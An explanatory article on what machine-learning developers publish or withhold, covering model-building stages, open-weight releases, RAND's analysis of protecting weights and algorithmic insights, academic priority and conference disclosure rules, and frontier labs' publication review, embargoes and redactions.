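# Openness and secrecy in machine-learning research: publication, confidentiality and leaks

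## What machine-learning researchers can share or withhold

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. University groups in the field publish most of their findings, often as preprints, which are papers put online before or without peer review. Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train models at or near the highest level of ability of their day. They publish research too, but they keep much of how they build those models secret.

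Each stage of making a model gives developers different things to share or withhold. These range from files that anyone could copy to knowledge that nobody ever wrote down.

### How developers make a large model

These models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, a program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, divides the work of developing a model into stages, which overlap in practice.

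Developers start by gathering text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material and put the rest into a uniform format. Apertus is a family of models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing center. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in more than 1,000 languages. This stage produces a dataset, the filtering code and decisions about which sources to mix and in what proportions.

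Developers also have to choose an architecture, the plan of the network. Most leading models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on the relevant parts of a text as they process each word. The plan can be short even for a huge model. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model, lists the main dimensions in one table: 2.8 trillion weights, 93 layers, and 896 specialized sub-networks, of which only 16 process any given token, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time.

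The model then learns from the bulk of the data in pre-training, a run that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The run produces a file of weights, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way), logs, and the code that coordinates the chips. It also depends on many settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. Practitioners call the full list of steps and settings a recipe.

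The pretrained model predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Post-training takes less computing power than pretraining but more human labor. It produces new weights, collections of example conversations and sometimes a written statement of how the model should behave. According to the same report, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so a growing share of the valuable know-how concerns these later stages.

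When deploying a model, a developer either lets people download the weights, which makes the model open-weight, or keeps them on its own servers and sells access. Customers can still collect a closed model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that the new model learns some of the other's abilities, and researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

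### What a release can contain

Developers can release these products in almost any combination. Xu and colleagues say full openness has five parts: weights, data, code, recipes and values (the published principles that shape the model's behavior). They published all five for Apertus 1.5, whose main code fills fourteen repositories. They note that developers of the strongest openly released models typically release only the weights.

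Some groups share more detailed records of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model trained on AMD chips and released with checkpoints from every major stage, the data mixtures and the training code. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a release with 386 saved training states and the exact order of the models' training data. With these, another group can restart a run partway through or look up which data came just before a change in a model's behavior, neither of which is possible with the final weights alone.

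Researchers can also publish recipes without releasing the weights. The recipes for the experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which first came out through Meta's research account, are online, but the researchers had clearance to release the weights of only 16 models. Anyone who wants the other 48 has to train them again. Released weights can come with conditions. Apertus users must first accept a use policy. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that the license of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

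Negative results are easy to withhold, because a finished model shows no trace of the attempts that failed. Xu and colleagues published theirs. They threw away the first stage of training for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, which has 8 billion weights, and started over. Small experiments had favored doubling the learning rate, but the advantage did not carry over to the real run. The launch scripts had also missed the best English web text, the mathematics and the code, because team members had stored the data in personal directories with no master list. For the larger model, which has 70 billion weights, the team instead compared learning rates by continuing an older checkpoint on unchanged data, and chose the doubled rate. A rival who had obtained only that number would have been wrong to use it for the smaller model.

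Researchers also have know-how that no publication fully captures, such as which warning signs to take seriously, which experiments to trust, and what a colleague tried two years ago. They can pass it on in conversation or take it with them to a new job.

### Why weights and insights differ as secrets

Researchers at RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, have studied how developers could protect both kinds of asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems. An insight may concern pre-training, post-training or running a finished model. The definition excludes weights and raw datasets. It also excludes knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into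 a proprietary implementation.

Weights are stored in large files. Kimi K3's is 1.56 terabytes, by Willison's account, and would take about a day and a half to copy over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second. A company can keep such a file on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers. But anyone who obtains the file can use it immediately on a powerful enough server. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), calls weights the crown jewels of an AI organization because they are the product of its combined spending on data, algorithms and computing power. Whoever has the weights can also modify them, and NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that customizing an existing model typically takes far less skill and computing power than training a new one.

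An insight takes up far less space than a weights file and does nothing by itself, but it can improve a whole series of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a competitor finding out about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, before the inventors published it. The competitor would have had no model to run, but could have made every later model of its own more useful. A stolen weights file would have given it only one model, which newer ones would overtake.

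From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Over the same period, the computing power developers used to train frontier models grew about fivefold a year. Together, the two trends increased what RAND calls effective compute around fifteenfold a year.

Profiting from an insight directly, though, takes chips, data and engineers. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of clever methods making up for scarce hardware, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The reported computing cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. A thief without such resources would have to sell the insight to someone who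 had them.

A weights file reveals some of the techniques used to produce it, so a company whose weights are leaked or stolen also exposes part of its know-how.

### Six properties of an insight

Insights vary so much that a single rule for protecting them would make little sense, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe each one by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a competitor would want it. Their examples range from the attention mechanism of the transformer to a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code to implement.

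Size separates them most sharply. Google researchers published the core of the transformer's attention in 2017 as a single formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V hold these lists for the whole text. Multiplying queries by keys scores how relevant each token is to each other token, and dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the model uses these weights to average the values. A competent engineer could memorize this calculation in a minute, and participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that such an insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Nobody can recite a training pipeline, so a thief would have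 to copy the files.

Access, meaning the number of people who need an insight to do their jobs, affects how easily a company can keep that insight secret. Everyone who writes or debugs the model's code has to understand the attention mechanism, so a company could hardly confine it to a small team. Many engineers also work on a pipeline, but most need to know only their own part, so fewer people could reveal all of it.

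An insight's medium is wherever it can be found, whether in documents, source code, slides, weights or memory. The attention mechanism would be found in all of them. A pipeline is mainly in code and configuration files, though these are seldom enough to run it. The Apertus team found that its conversion tool dropped one setting without warning, which made converted models look worse than they were, and that the supercomputer's cleanup policy had deleted part of the prepared data mid-project. People who have dealt with such incidents know things about a pipeline that are not in its code.

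Observability is the extent to which outsiders can infer an insight from a product. They may partly work out a model's architecture from its outputs, benchmark scores and response speed. For example, plain attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, and careful timing might hint at this. Outsiders can observe much less of a training pipeline. Sometimes the product itself reveals the idea. Once companies sold models that reason at length before answering, every competitor knew that such models were possible.

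Attention also transfers well. Developers first used the transformer, which is built on attention, for translation and then for speech and images. Optimizers, the rules for adjusting weights during training, can spread in the same way. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the open frontier mixture-of-experts models (the design of Kimi K3) released since 2025 with disclosed recipes adopted Muon in place of the earlier standard optimizer, AdamW. A training pipeline transfers less well, because engineers write it for particular machines and a particular model. When the Apertus team moved a run to more processors on the same supercomputer, its usual method of redistributing the saved training state failed, and engineers had to redistribute it by hand.

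An insight's shelf life depends on how long it stays useful and how long it takes somebody else to find it. Attention has stayed useful for nine years, and Kimi K3 uses newer variants of it. It is much less certain how long Google could have kept it secret, because academic researchers had published an earlier form in 2014 and competitors already had the main idea. A pipeline probably becomes outdated faster as chips and architectures change, but a competitor is unlikely to write the same one by chance.

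Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. They offer this as a qualitative judgment and did not measure it. If it holds, a company cannot assume that its most valuable ideas are too large to leak easily.

### From open publication to partial secrecy

Through the 2010s, companies published insights of this kind much as universities did. A University of Toronto group described dropout, a way to keep networks from memorizing their examples, in 2014, and Google published its transformer paper in 2017. In January 2020 OpenAI published scaling laws, which predict how a language model improves with size, data and computing power. In March 2022 DeepMind still published a major revision of them, and OpenAI explained how it had used human feedback to train its models to follow instructions. A year later OpenAI withheld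 the model's size, architecture, hardware and training data from its technical report on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind subsequently embargoed some of its papers. The secrecy is only partial. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and those of a successor that November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models, and least about the systems that companies use only internally.

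## How university groups publish, and what makes them open

University groups mostly still publish as they did before companies became secretive. But a finding starts out private and reaches people outside the group in stages, often over a year or more.

### From first experiment to thesis

Suppose a doctoral student discovers that a small change to an optimizer makes language models train faster. For the first few weeks, only the student, the adviser and a collaborator or two know about it. The student then presents early results at the group's weekly meeting to perhaps twenty people, some of whom will soon leave for summer jobs at companies. The listeners normally sign nothing, but they leave the idea alone out of courtesy and because they want the same treatment for their own ideas.

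After more experiments, the group writes a paper and usually posts it as a preprint on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators screen papers but do not peer-review them. Anyone can then read it, including engineers at frontier labs.

The group also sends the paper to a conference. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, and the best-known general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. For 2026, NeurIPS set a deadline of May 6 for full papers and scheduled reviews for July 22, decisions for September 24 and the conference for December. A group that posted no preprint would have shown its paper only to reviewers and organizers for the about twenty weeks between submission and decision.

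Reviewing is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Under its author handbook (2026), NeurIPS still allows preprints with authors' names and tells reviewers not to look for them. The organizers want authors to have a public, dated record of their work and other researchers to see it promptly.

Authors can attach code to a submission, so reviewers may see it before anyone else outside the group. Reviewers must keep it confidential and use it only for the review. Groups that release code often do so with the preprint or once a conference has accepted the paper. The student then gives talks at the conference, at other universities and at companies, where listeners can ask about failed attempts and practical details the paper left out. The thesis comes last, usually long after specialists have learned the main result. Universities normally place theses in a public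 repository, though many let students request a delay.

### Credit for being first

In a 1942 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton called the ideal behind this system "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Later writers often call it communality. Under this norm, findings belong to the whole community because scientists build on earlier work, and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition. Secrecy violates the norm. A company can profit from a trade secret as long as its competitors don't learn it, but a scientist who follows Merton's norm gets nothing for a finding until other people know about it.

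Scientists care a great deal about who was first. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* (Vale and Hyman, 2016) divides establishing priority into disclosure, when the discoverer makes the finding public, and validation, when other scientists judge whether it is correct and important. Biologists traditionally did both by publishing in a journal. Machine-learning researchers can disclose a result in a preprint as soon as the paper is ready and leave validation to a conference months later.

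In explaining their submission rules for 2027, ICLR's organizers say that peer review helps institutions decide how to allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. Doctoral students also need papers to finish their degrees and find work. The organizers write that growing competition for jobs pushes even established researchers to use AI tools to produce more papers than the field can review. They now allow each author at most 20 submissions, and they doubt that anyone could contribute meaningfully to that many. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before.

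### Why academics stay silent before they publish

The same rewards give academics a reason to say little until they can claim a result. Someone who describes a half-finished idea may be scooped, meaning another group publishes the work first and takes the credit.

*Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 7,103 faculty members in nine fields about what they share before publication and why. According to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*, around 40% of computer scientists reported sharing results before final publication, compared with 55% of engineers and much higher percentages in less applied fields. The survey covered computer science as a whole, so machine-learning groups, which often post preprints, may well share more.

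Researchers have studied outright refusals to share data mostly in the life sciences. *Codifying Collegiality* (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, 2014) describes a survey from 2000 in which 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld data in some way during the previous three years. It lists protecting a scientific lead as an important motive, along with the data's commercial value. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that the survey covered more than 1,800 scientists and that those who withheld data were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding.

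Students and junior researchers are also refused data and materials. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences at 50 US universities. Other scientists had denied 23.0% of them information, data, materials or programming connected with published research, and 20.6% had been refused access connected with unpublished research. Only 7.9% admitted to refusing another academic's request about their own published work. This figure may be lower because some were reluctant to admit refusing, or because a small number of scientists turned down many requests. About half of the trainees said that withholding had slowed their own research. The survey also included a comparison group from computer science and chemical engineering, and the study's researchers judged withholding to be worse in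 the life sciences.

Opinions about the norm are mixed. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* summarizes one survey in which researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) endorsed Merton's norms more than their opposites. In another survey, UK academics supported common ownership of findings but also leaned toward secretiveness.

Competition seems to explain part of the difference between fields. In interviews for *How Do Scientists Define Openness?*, researchers who worked with animals in crowded biomedical fields felt pressure to withhold resources, while plant scientists worried less about being scooped. Machine learning is very crowded, so its researchers have good reason to worry. But preprints shorten the time they need to keep quiet, and the public date stamp gives them evidence if someone disputes who was first. *Technical and social issues influencing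 the adoption of preprints* cites a survey by bioRxiv, a preprint archive for biology, in which about 2% of respondents said they had lost priority or publication in their chosen journal because they posted a preprint. That figure may understate the risk, since the scientists with most to lose may never have posted one.

NeurIPS also makes it easier to publish after a rival has posted similar work. For its 2026 conference, reviewers could not reject a paper because of similar work that had appeared online after March 1. A group could therefore still publish if a rival's paper had appeared up to nine weeks before the deadline, although the organizers expected the group to cite and discuss that paper.

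EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed in July 2020 to build a public replica of OpenAI's GPT-3, went further and gave up the quiet period. Its members plan projects and discuss results on an open chat server, where anyone can read their half-formed conjectures and negative results. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *EleutherAI* that this lets better-funded labs take an idea, finish it faster and publish it without giving credit, but they decided the benefits were worth the risk. They also knew of no other major lab that worked mainly in public, which suggests that the typical university group publishes openly but does its research in private.

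### How the field built its open habits

In the 1990s many researchers published in the journal *Machine Learning*, which belonged to the commercial publisher Kluwer. On October 8, 2001, forty members of its editorial board announced that they had resigned. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter, which survives as *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. They objected that universities had to pay $1,050 a year for unrestricted access, and individuals $120, when the internet could carry papers to everyone. None of the money went to authors. The signatories, among them Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which made its articles free to read and let authors keep their copyright. Gavaghan (2001), in *The future's bright, the future's online*, credits Leslie Pack Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, with founding JMLR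 in the spring of 2000.

The old journal was less closed than the letter implied. Its executive editor, Robert Holte, replied that authors could already post their papers on their websites and that Kluwer made every paper free online from acceptance until it appeared in print. He added that a third of the board had stayed, which would put the full board at about sixty. Harnad (2001) argued in *Constructive response and policy from Kluwer* that researchers needed only the right to post their papers and were wasting their effort on boycotts and rival journals.

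Harnad turned out to be partly right, because preprints became the usual way for machine-learning researchers to make their papers free. The physicist Paul Ginsparg had started arXiv in 1991 for his own field, and computer scientists later adopted it. But machine-learning researchers also continued to dislike paywalls. When the publisher of *Nature* planned a subscription journal for machine learning in 2018, thousands of researchers pledged not to submit work to it. AI News' *AI researchers boycott science journal* (2018) reports that one of the forty editors, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, published a statement against the plan and recalled the resignation of 2001.

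ICLR, which first met in 2013, also opened up its reviewing. Its organizers post reviews online and eventually reveal who wrote every paper, whether accepted or not.

Under its rules for the 2020 conference, NeurIPS expected researchers to release the code for accepted papers but did not require it. In 2026 the conference also added an official track for papers that try to reproduce earlier results. Researchers had long had little incentive to check other people's work, since credit goes to whoever was first.

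### Conference rules in 2026

The three conferences differ most in what happens to rejected papers. The ICLR column below gives the rules for its 2027 meeting, for which authors submitted papers in September 2026.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| During review | Papers and reviews confidential | Papers and reviews confidential | Reviews and a discussion period open to the public |
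| Accepted papers | Final paper, reviews and discussion public | The same, plus the version first submitted | Paper, reviews and comments public |
| Rejected papers | Public only if the authors choose | Public only if the authors choose | Public, with the authors' names |
| Code | Encouraged, with some route to reproduction required | Encouraged, and counts in the decision | Encouraged |

Submitting a paper to ICLR discloses it. Authors can withdraw a paper after the deadline, but the organizers leave it online and immediately add the authors' names, so a company that changed its mind about publishing a method could not take it back. At NeurIPS and ICML, a company can still keep the method private by withdrawing the paper before it is accepted. ICML began publishing original submissions only in 2026, when it also gave authors the option to make rejected submissions public.

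NeurIPS authors must fill in a checklist about their experiments, data and code, and the organizers reject, without review, any paper that lacks it. According to the NeurIPS template, reviewers may not reject a paper just because the authors withheld the code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. But authors must give other researchers some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results. For a new algorithm, they should explain how to reproduce it, and for a new architecture, they should describe it fully. For a new model, they should offer either access to it or a way to build it again. Access may be limited to registered users, so a company can publish a paper about a model without releasing its weights.

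The conference's ethics code asks for restraint in some cases. Authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, and those who find a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

Reviewers may not share submissions or use the ideas in them until the work is public and the authors have given any permission needed. The names of authors and reviewers are also confidential. ICLR (2026) says that a malicious user exploited the programming interface of OpenReview, the website that runs the review process, to collect and release the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of ICLR 2026 submissions. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed immediately.

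### University limits on secrecy

Universities have rules about which research they will accept. Stanford's policy on openness in research bars research programs that require secrecy, with narrow exceptions. It lets a sponsor delay publication by at most 90 days to review a manuscript or apply for a patent.

Disputes in medicine gave universities a reason to write down limits on sponsors' control over publication. Boots Pharmaceutical tried to stop researchers at the University of California, San Francisco from publishing a finding that its thyroid drug Synthroid worked no better than generic versions. After a similar dispute involving one of its researchers, the University of Toronto banned contract clauses that let sponsors suppress or censor results. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* found that most US and Canadian research universities had written policies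 limiting publication delays, usually to less than six months. Sponsors may use that time only to check the paper for their confidential information and to prepare patent applications.

The same work cites a survey of over 2,000 academic life scientists, conducted around the time of these disputes, in which 20% had delayed a publication by more than six months. Of those, 28% had done so to slow the spread of unwelcome results, or about one in eighteen of all those surveyed. Limits on sponsors do not prevent delays that scientists choose themselves, which the survey counted along with those that sponsors imposed.

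US export law gives universities another reason to refuse secrecy. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export and require a license. The rules exempt fundamental research, which a 1985 presidential directive defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If a university signed a contract that let a sponsor forbid publication, the project could lose the exemption, and the group might need licenses before some of its foreign students could take part. A short review before publication, to check for patents or the sponsor's own secrets, does not remove the exemption.

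But universities also own patents, and their commercial offices sometimes ask researchers to keep quiet about their work. In *"Open science" meets commercial realities*, a 2025 interview study of synthetic biology in Australia, one scientist recalled that the university's commercialization office wanted the group to "say nothing" until a certain point in the patenting process. Another said that publication policies encouraged sharing everything, technology-transfer policies encouraged sharing nothing, and researchers were left to choose. Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed 1,165 US life scientists in 2013. 65% of respondents said NIH policies had encouraged sharing, while 25% said technology-transfer policies, other than agreements on exchanging materials, had discouraged it.

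### Between university and company

Many academics depend on companies for computing power, data or salaries. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025), by the institute's directors and a colleague, argues that universities can put openness first because they do not exist mainly to earn money for shareholders. It also acknowledges that universities lack the computing power, data and software engineers to train students in building large models. Students who want that experience often have to get it inside a company.

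Some professors also work for companies. Hinton, one of the forty editors who resigned in 2001, divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google from 2013 to 2023. A professor with both jobs can publish university work freely but needs the company's approval to publish work done there, and cannot easily forget what they learned at one job while doing the other. To manage conflicts of interest, NeurIPS requires researchers to list all their affiliations, including consulting that takes up a fifth of their time, and its system keeps their papers away from reviewers who share one. If a paper is accepted, its authors must also declare part-time jobs, sabbaticals and other financial ties from the previous 36 months. These disclosures do not show what a company prevented an author from including.

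Students have less freedom on internships, where they typically sign a confidentiality agreement (NDA) and need the company's permission to publish their work. If the company refuses, a summer's work may produce no paper or thesis chapter, and the student may be unable to explain it to their adviser. Companies that want to attract good students therefore have some reason to let interns publish.

Academics can also come to depend on a company's secrets without working for it, by running experiments on closed models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines what such experiments can establish. Researchers can use a closed model to show that some system can do a task, or to produce a solution that people can check for themselves. Claims about how a model behaves in general are harder to support, because the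 company may change the model without notice. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

Outsiders also cannot tell which part of a commercial product caused a result. The product may combine the language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and an arithmetic score may depend more on the calculator than on the model. Companies could solve part of the problem by letting researchers choose an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did both with adequate assurances. They recommend that researchers at least report the approximate version and the date of each experiment, so that readers know when not to expect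 the same behavior.

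## How companies decide what to publish

If a researcher at a frontier lab had discovered the doctoral student's optimizer improvement, the first few months might have been similar, with experiments, a talk to colleagues and a draft paper. But the company owns the work, so the researcher needs permission to show the draft to anyone outside. Companies seldom publish their rules for granting permission, and most of what outsiders know comes from former employees, journalists and occasional public disputes.

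### A paper's route through review

The researcher's manager usually reads the draft first. In a large company, it then typically goes to several other groups. Senior researchers check whether the result is right and whether a competitor could use it. Lawyers look for partners' confidential information and for inventions to patent, because in most countries an inventor who publishes before filing an application loses the right to a patent. The product team checks whether the method is part of a model the company sells or is about to sell, and communications staff consider how the press might report the paper. Safety staff may also object if the method would help people misuse models.

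Google's reviewers were rejecting papers well before the company had a chatbot to protect. In 2020 they rejected a paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, and co-authors from inside and outside the company. A manager told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that Gebru and her co-authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks and had ignored relevant research. Gebru objected to how Google had handled the review and left that December, though she and the company disagreed about whether she had resigned or been fired. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for sensitive topics and that managers had asked researchers on at least three papers not to cast its technology in a negative light.

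The company has to decide before the conference deadline whether a paper can be published. ICLR keeps withdrawn papers online, so a decision made after submission would come too late to keep the paper private. The company's reviewers can approve the paper as it is, delay it for some months, have the authors remove details, or refuse publication.

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made its review of research papers much stricter, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules required several approvals before publication and placed a six-month embargo on certain papers, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Nolan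 (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the embargo applied to some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

Suppose the optimizer paper had been ready on April 20, 2026, and DeepMind had placed it under a six-month embargo that day. The researcher would have missed the NeurIPS deadline in May and the ICLR deadline in September, and could not have posted a preprint until October 20. The next of the three big conferences would have been ICML, which usually takes submissions in January. A university group that found the same improvement in June would have received the credit. NeurIPS's nine-week grace period for similar work would not have helped, because the embargo lasts almost three times as long.

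DeepMind also refused to publish some papers. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which ITdaily says it did to avoid appearing hostile. These refusals have little to do with protecting a technical lead. Unlike a new training method, a benchmark table in which Gemini comes second would hardly help a competitor build anything, though customers and other researchers could have used it.

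Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times the company would not release the transformer paper today. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. Both accounts can be true, because a lab can publish many papers and still hold back the few that matter most to its competitors.

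Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold as readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Sherwood News reports that more than 2 million researchers in 190 countries use it. As reported, the embargo would not cover AlphaFold, since Google does not compete with OpenAI in biology. But DeepMind had already become more guarded in biology too. It published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code, and released the code for academic use that November, after scientists protested.

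Since then DeepMind has moved closer to its parent company. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive. Engineers told Nolan (2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*) that the lab was losing some of its independence, while a Google spokesperson said it would keep its research autonomy. Neither of Nolan's articles mentions the publication rules being loosened. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies in general as keeping research private that they might once have shared.

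### Publishing with details removed

Authors can often get a paper approved by cutting details from it. The published version may still be very detailed about things that competitors do not need. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of models that people can run on their own machines. In the model card, OpenAI gives the number and size of the attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention calculation in each layer), the method for extending the models to texts of 131,072 tokens, and the vocabulary size of 201,088 tokens. It describes the training data as a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens. Anyone with the weights could have worked out most of the architecture anyway, but not which texts OpenAI had chosen or how it had filtered them.

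Companies also edit what outsiders write about them. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and saw a great deal of private data. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents, so METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

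Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a private version and a redacted public one. After reading the report and other internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public can therefore learn that an informed outsider partly disagreed with the company, but cannot check all the evidence.

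### Other developers' policies

Anthropic decides what to publish by subject. In a 2023 statement on safety, it said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. In 2024 it still described its practice as publishing safety research and holding back capability findings. The two kinds of research are not always easy to separate. Training models on people's judgments made them better behaved and also much more useful, so a company following the rule strictly might have kept the method secret.

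In 2026 Anthropic also began to publish figures about its own operations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Competitors can learn something about Anthropic's priorities from these figures, but not how to train a model.

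OpenAI seems to decide case by case what to publish. It withheld nearly everything about how it built GPT-4, later gave away the weights of gpt-oss, and in 2026 published many results from models it had not released.

Meta was for several years the largest American company to release the weights of its best models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in 2024 that this did not undercut the company because selling access to models was not its business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. A company can also permit the release of only part of a project. *Physics of Language Models* came out with its recipes but without most of its weights.

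Chinese developers now publish the most about models near the frontier. When DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it let anyone use them commercially. It also published a paper explaining how it had trained the model by reinforcement learning and describing two approaches that had failed. It did not release the training data. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy could delay competitors only for a while, and that open publication helped the company attract talented people. Moonshot has taken a similar approach with its Kimi models, though at least one license has more conditions.

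### Weighing publication against a lead

A company reviewer who wanted to be systematic could compare two amounts. Publishing pays if

B > m × v

where B is the value of everything publication brings the company, m is the number of months of lead it gives up, and v is what a month of lead is worth. The months given up are only those that publication costs, since competitors might soon have found the idea anyway.

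Hiring is the benefit of publishing that researchers mention most. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some left DeepMind for that reason. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people worldwide for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

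But the figures are weak evidence for that. DeepMind staff also blamed low morale, rivals' pay offers, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. A quarter of the people who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, which also holds back capability research. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025. A lab can evidently recruit well without letting its researchers publish everything, if it offers other things.

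Publication also brings improvements from outside. OpenAI used Google's transformer to build the models that later threatened Google's search business, but Google benefited in turn when OpenAI published its scaling laws, which DeepMind could test and correct. A company that publishes nothing can still read what others publish, so this benefit of publishing depends on whether others would stop if the company did. Adoption matters most for open-weight models, because outside engineers write software for a model they can download, adapt it to new languages and report its faults, at no cost to the developer.

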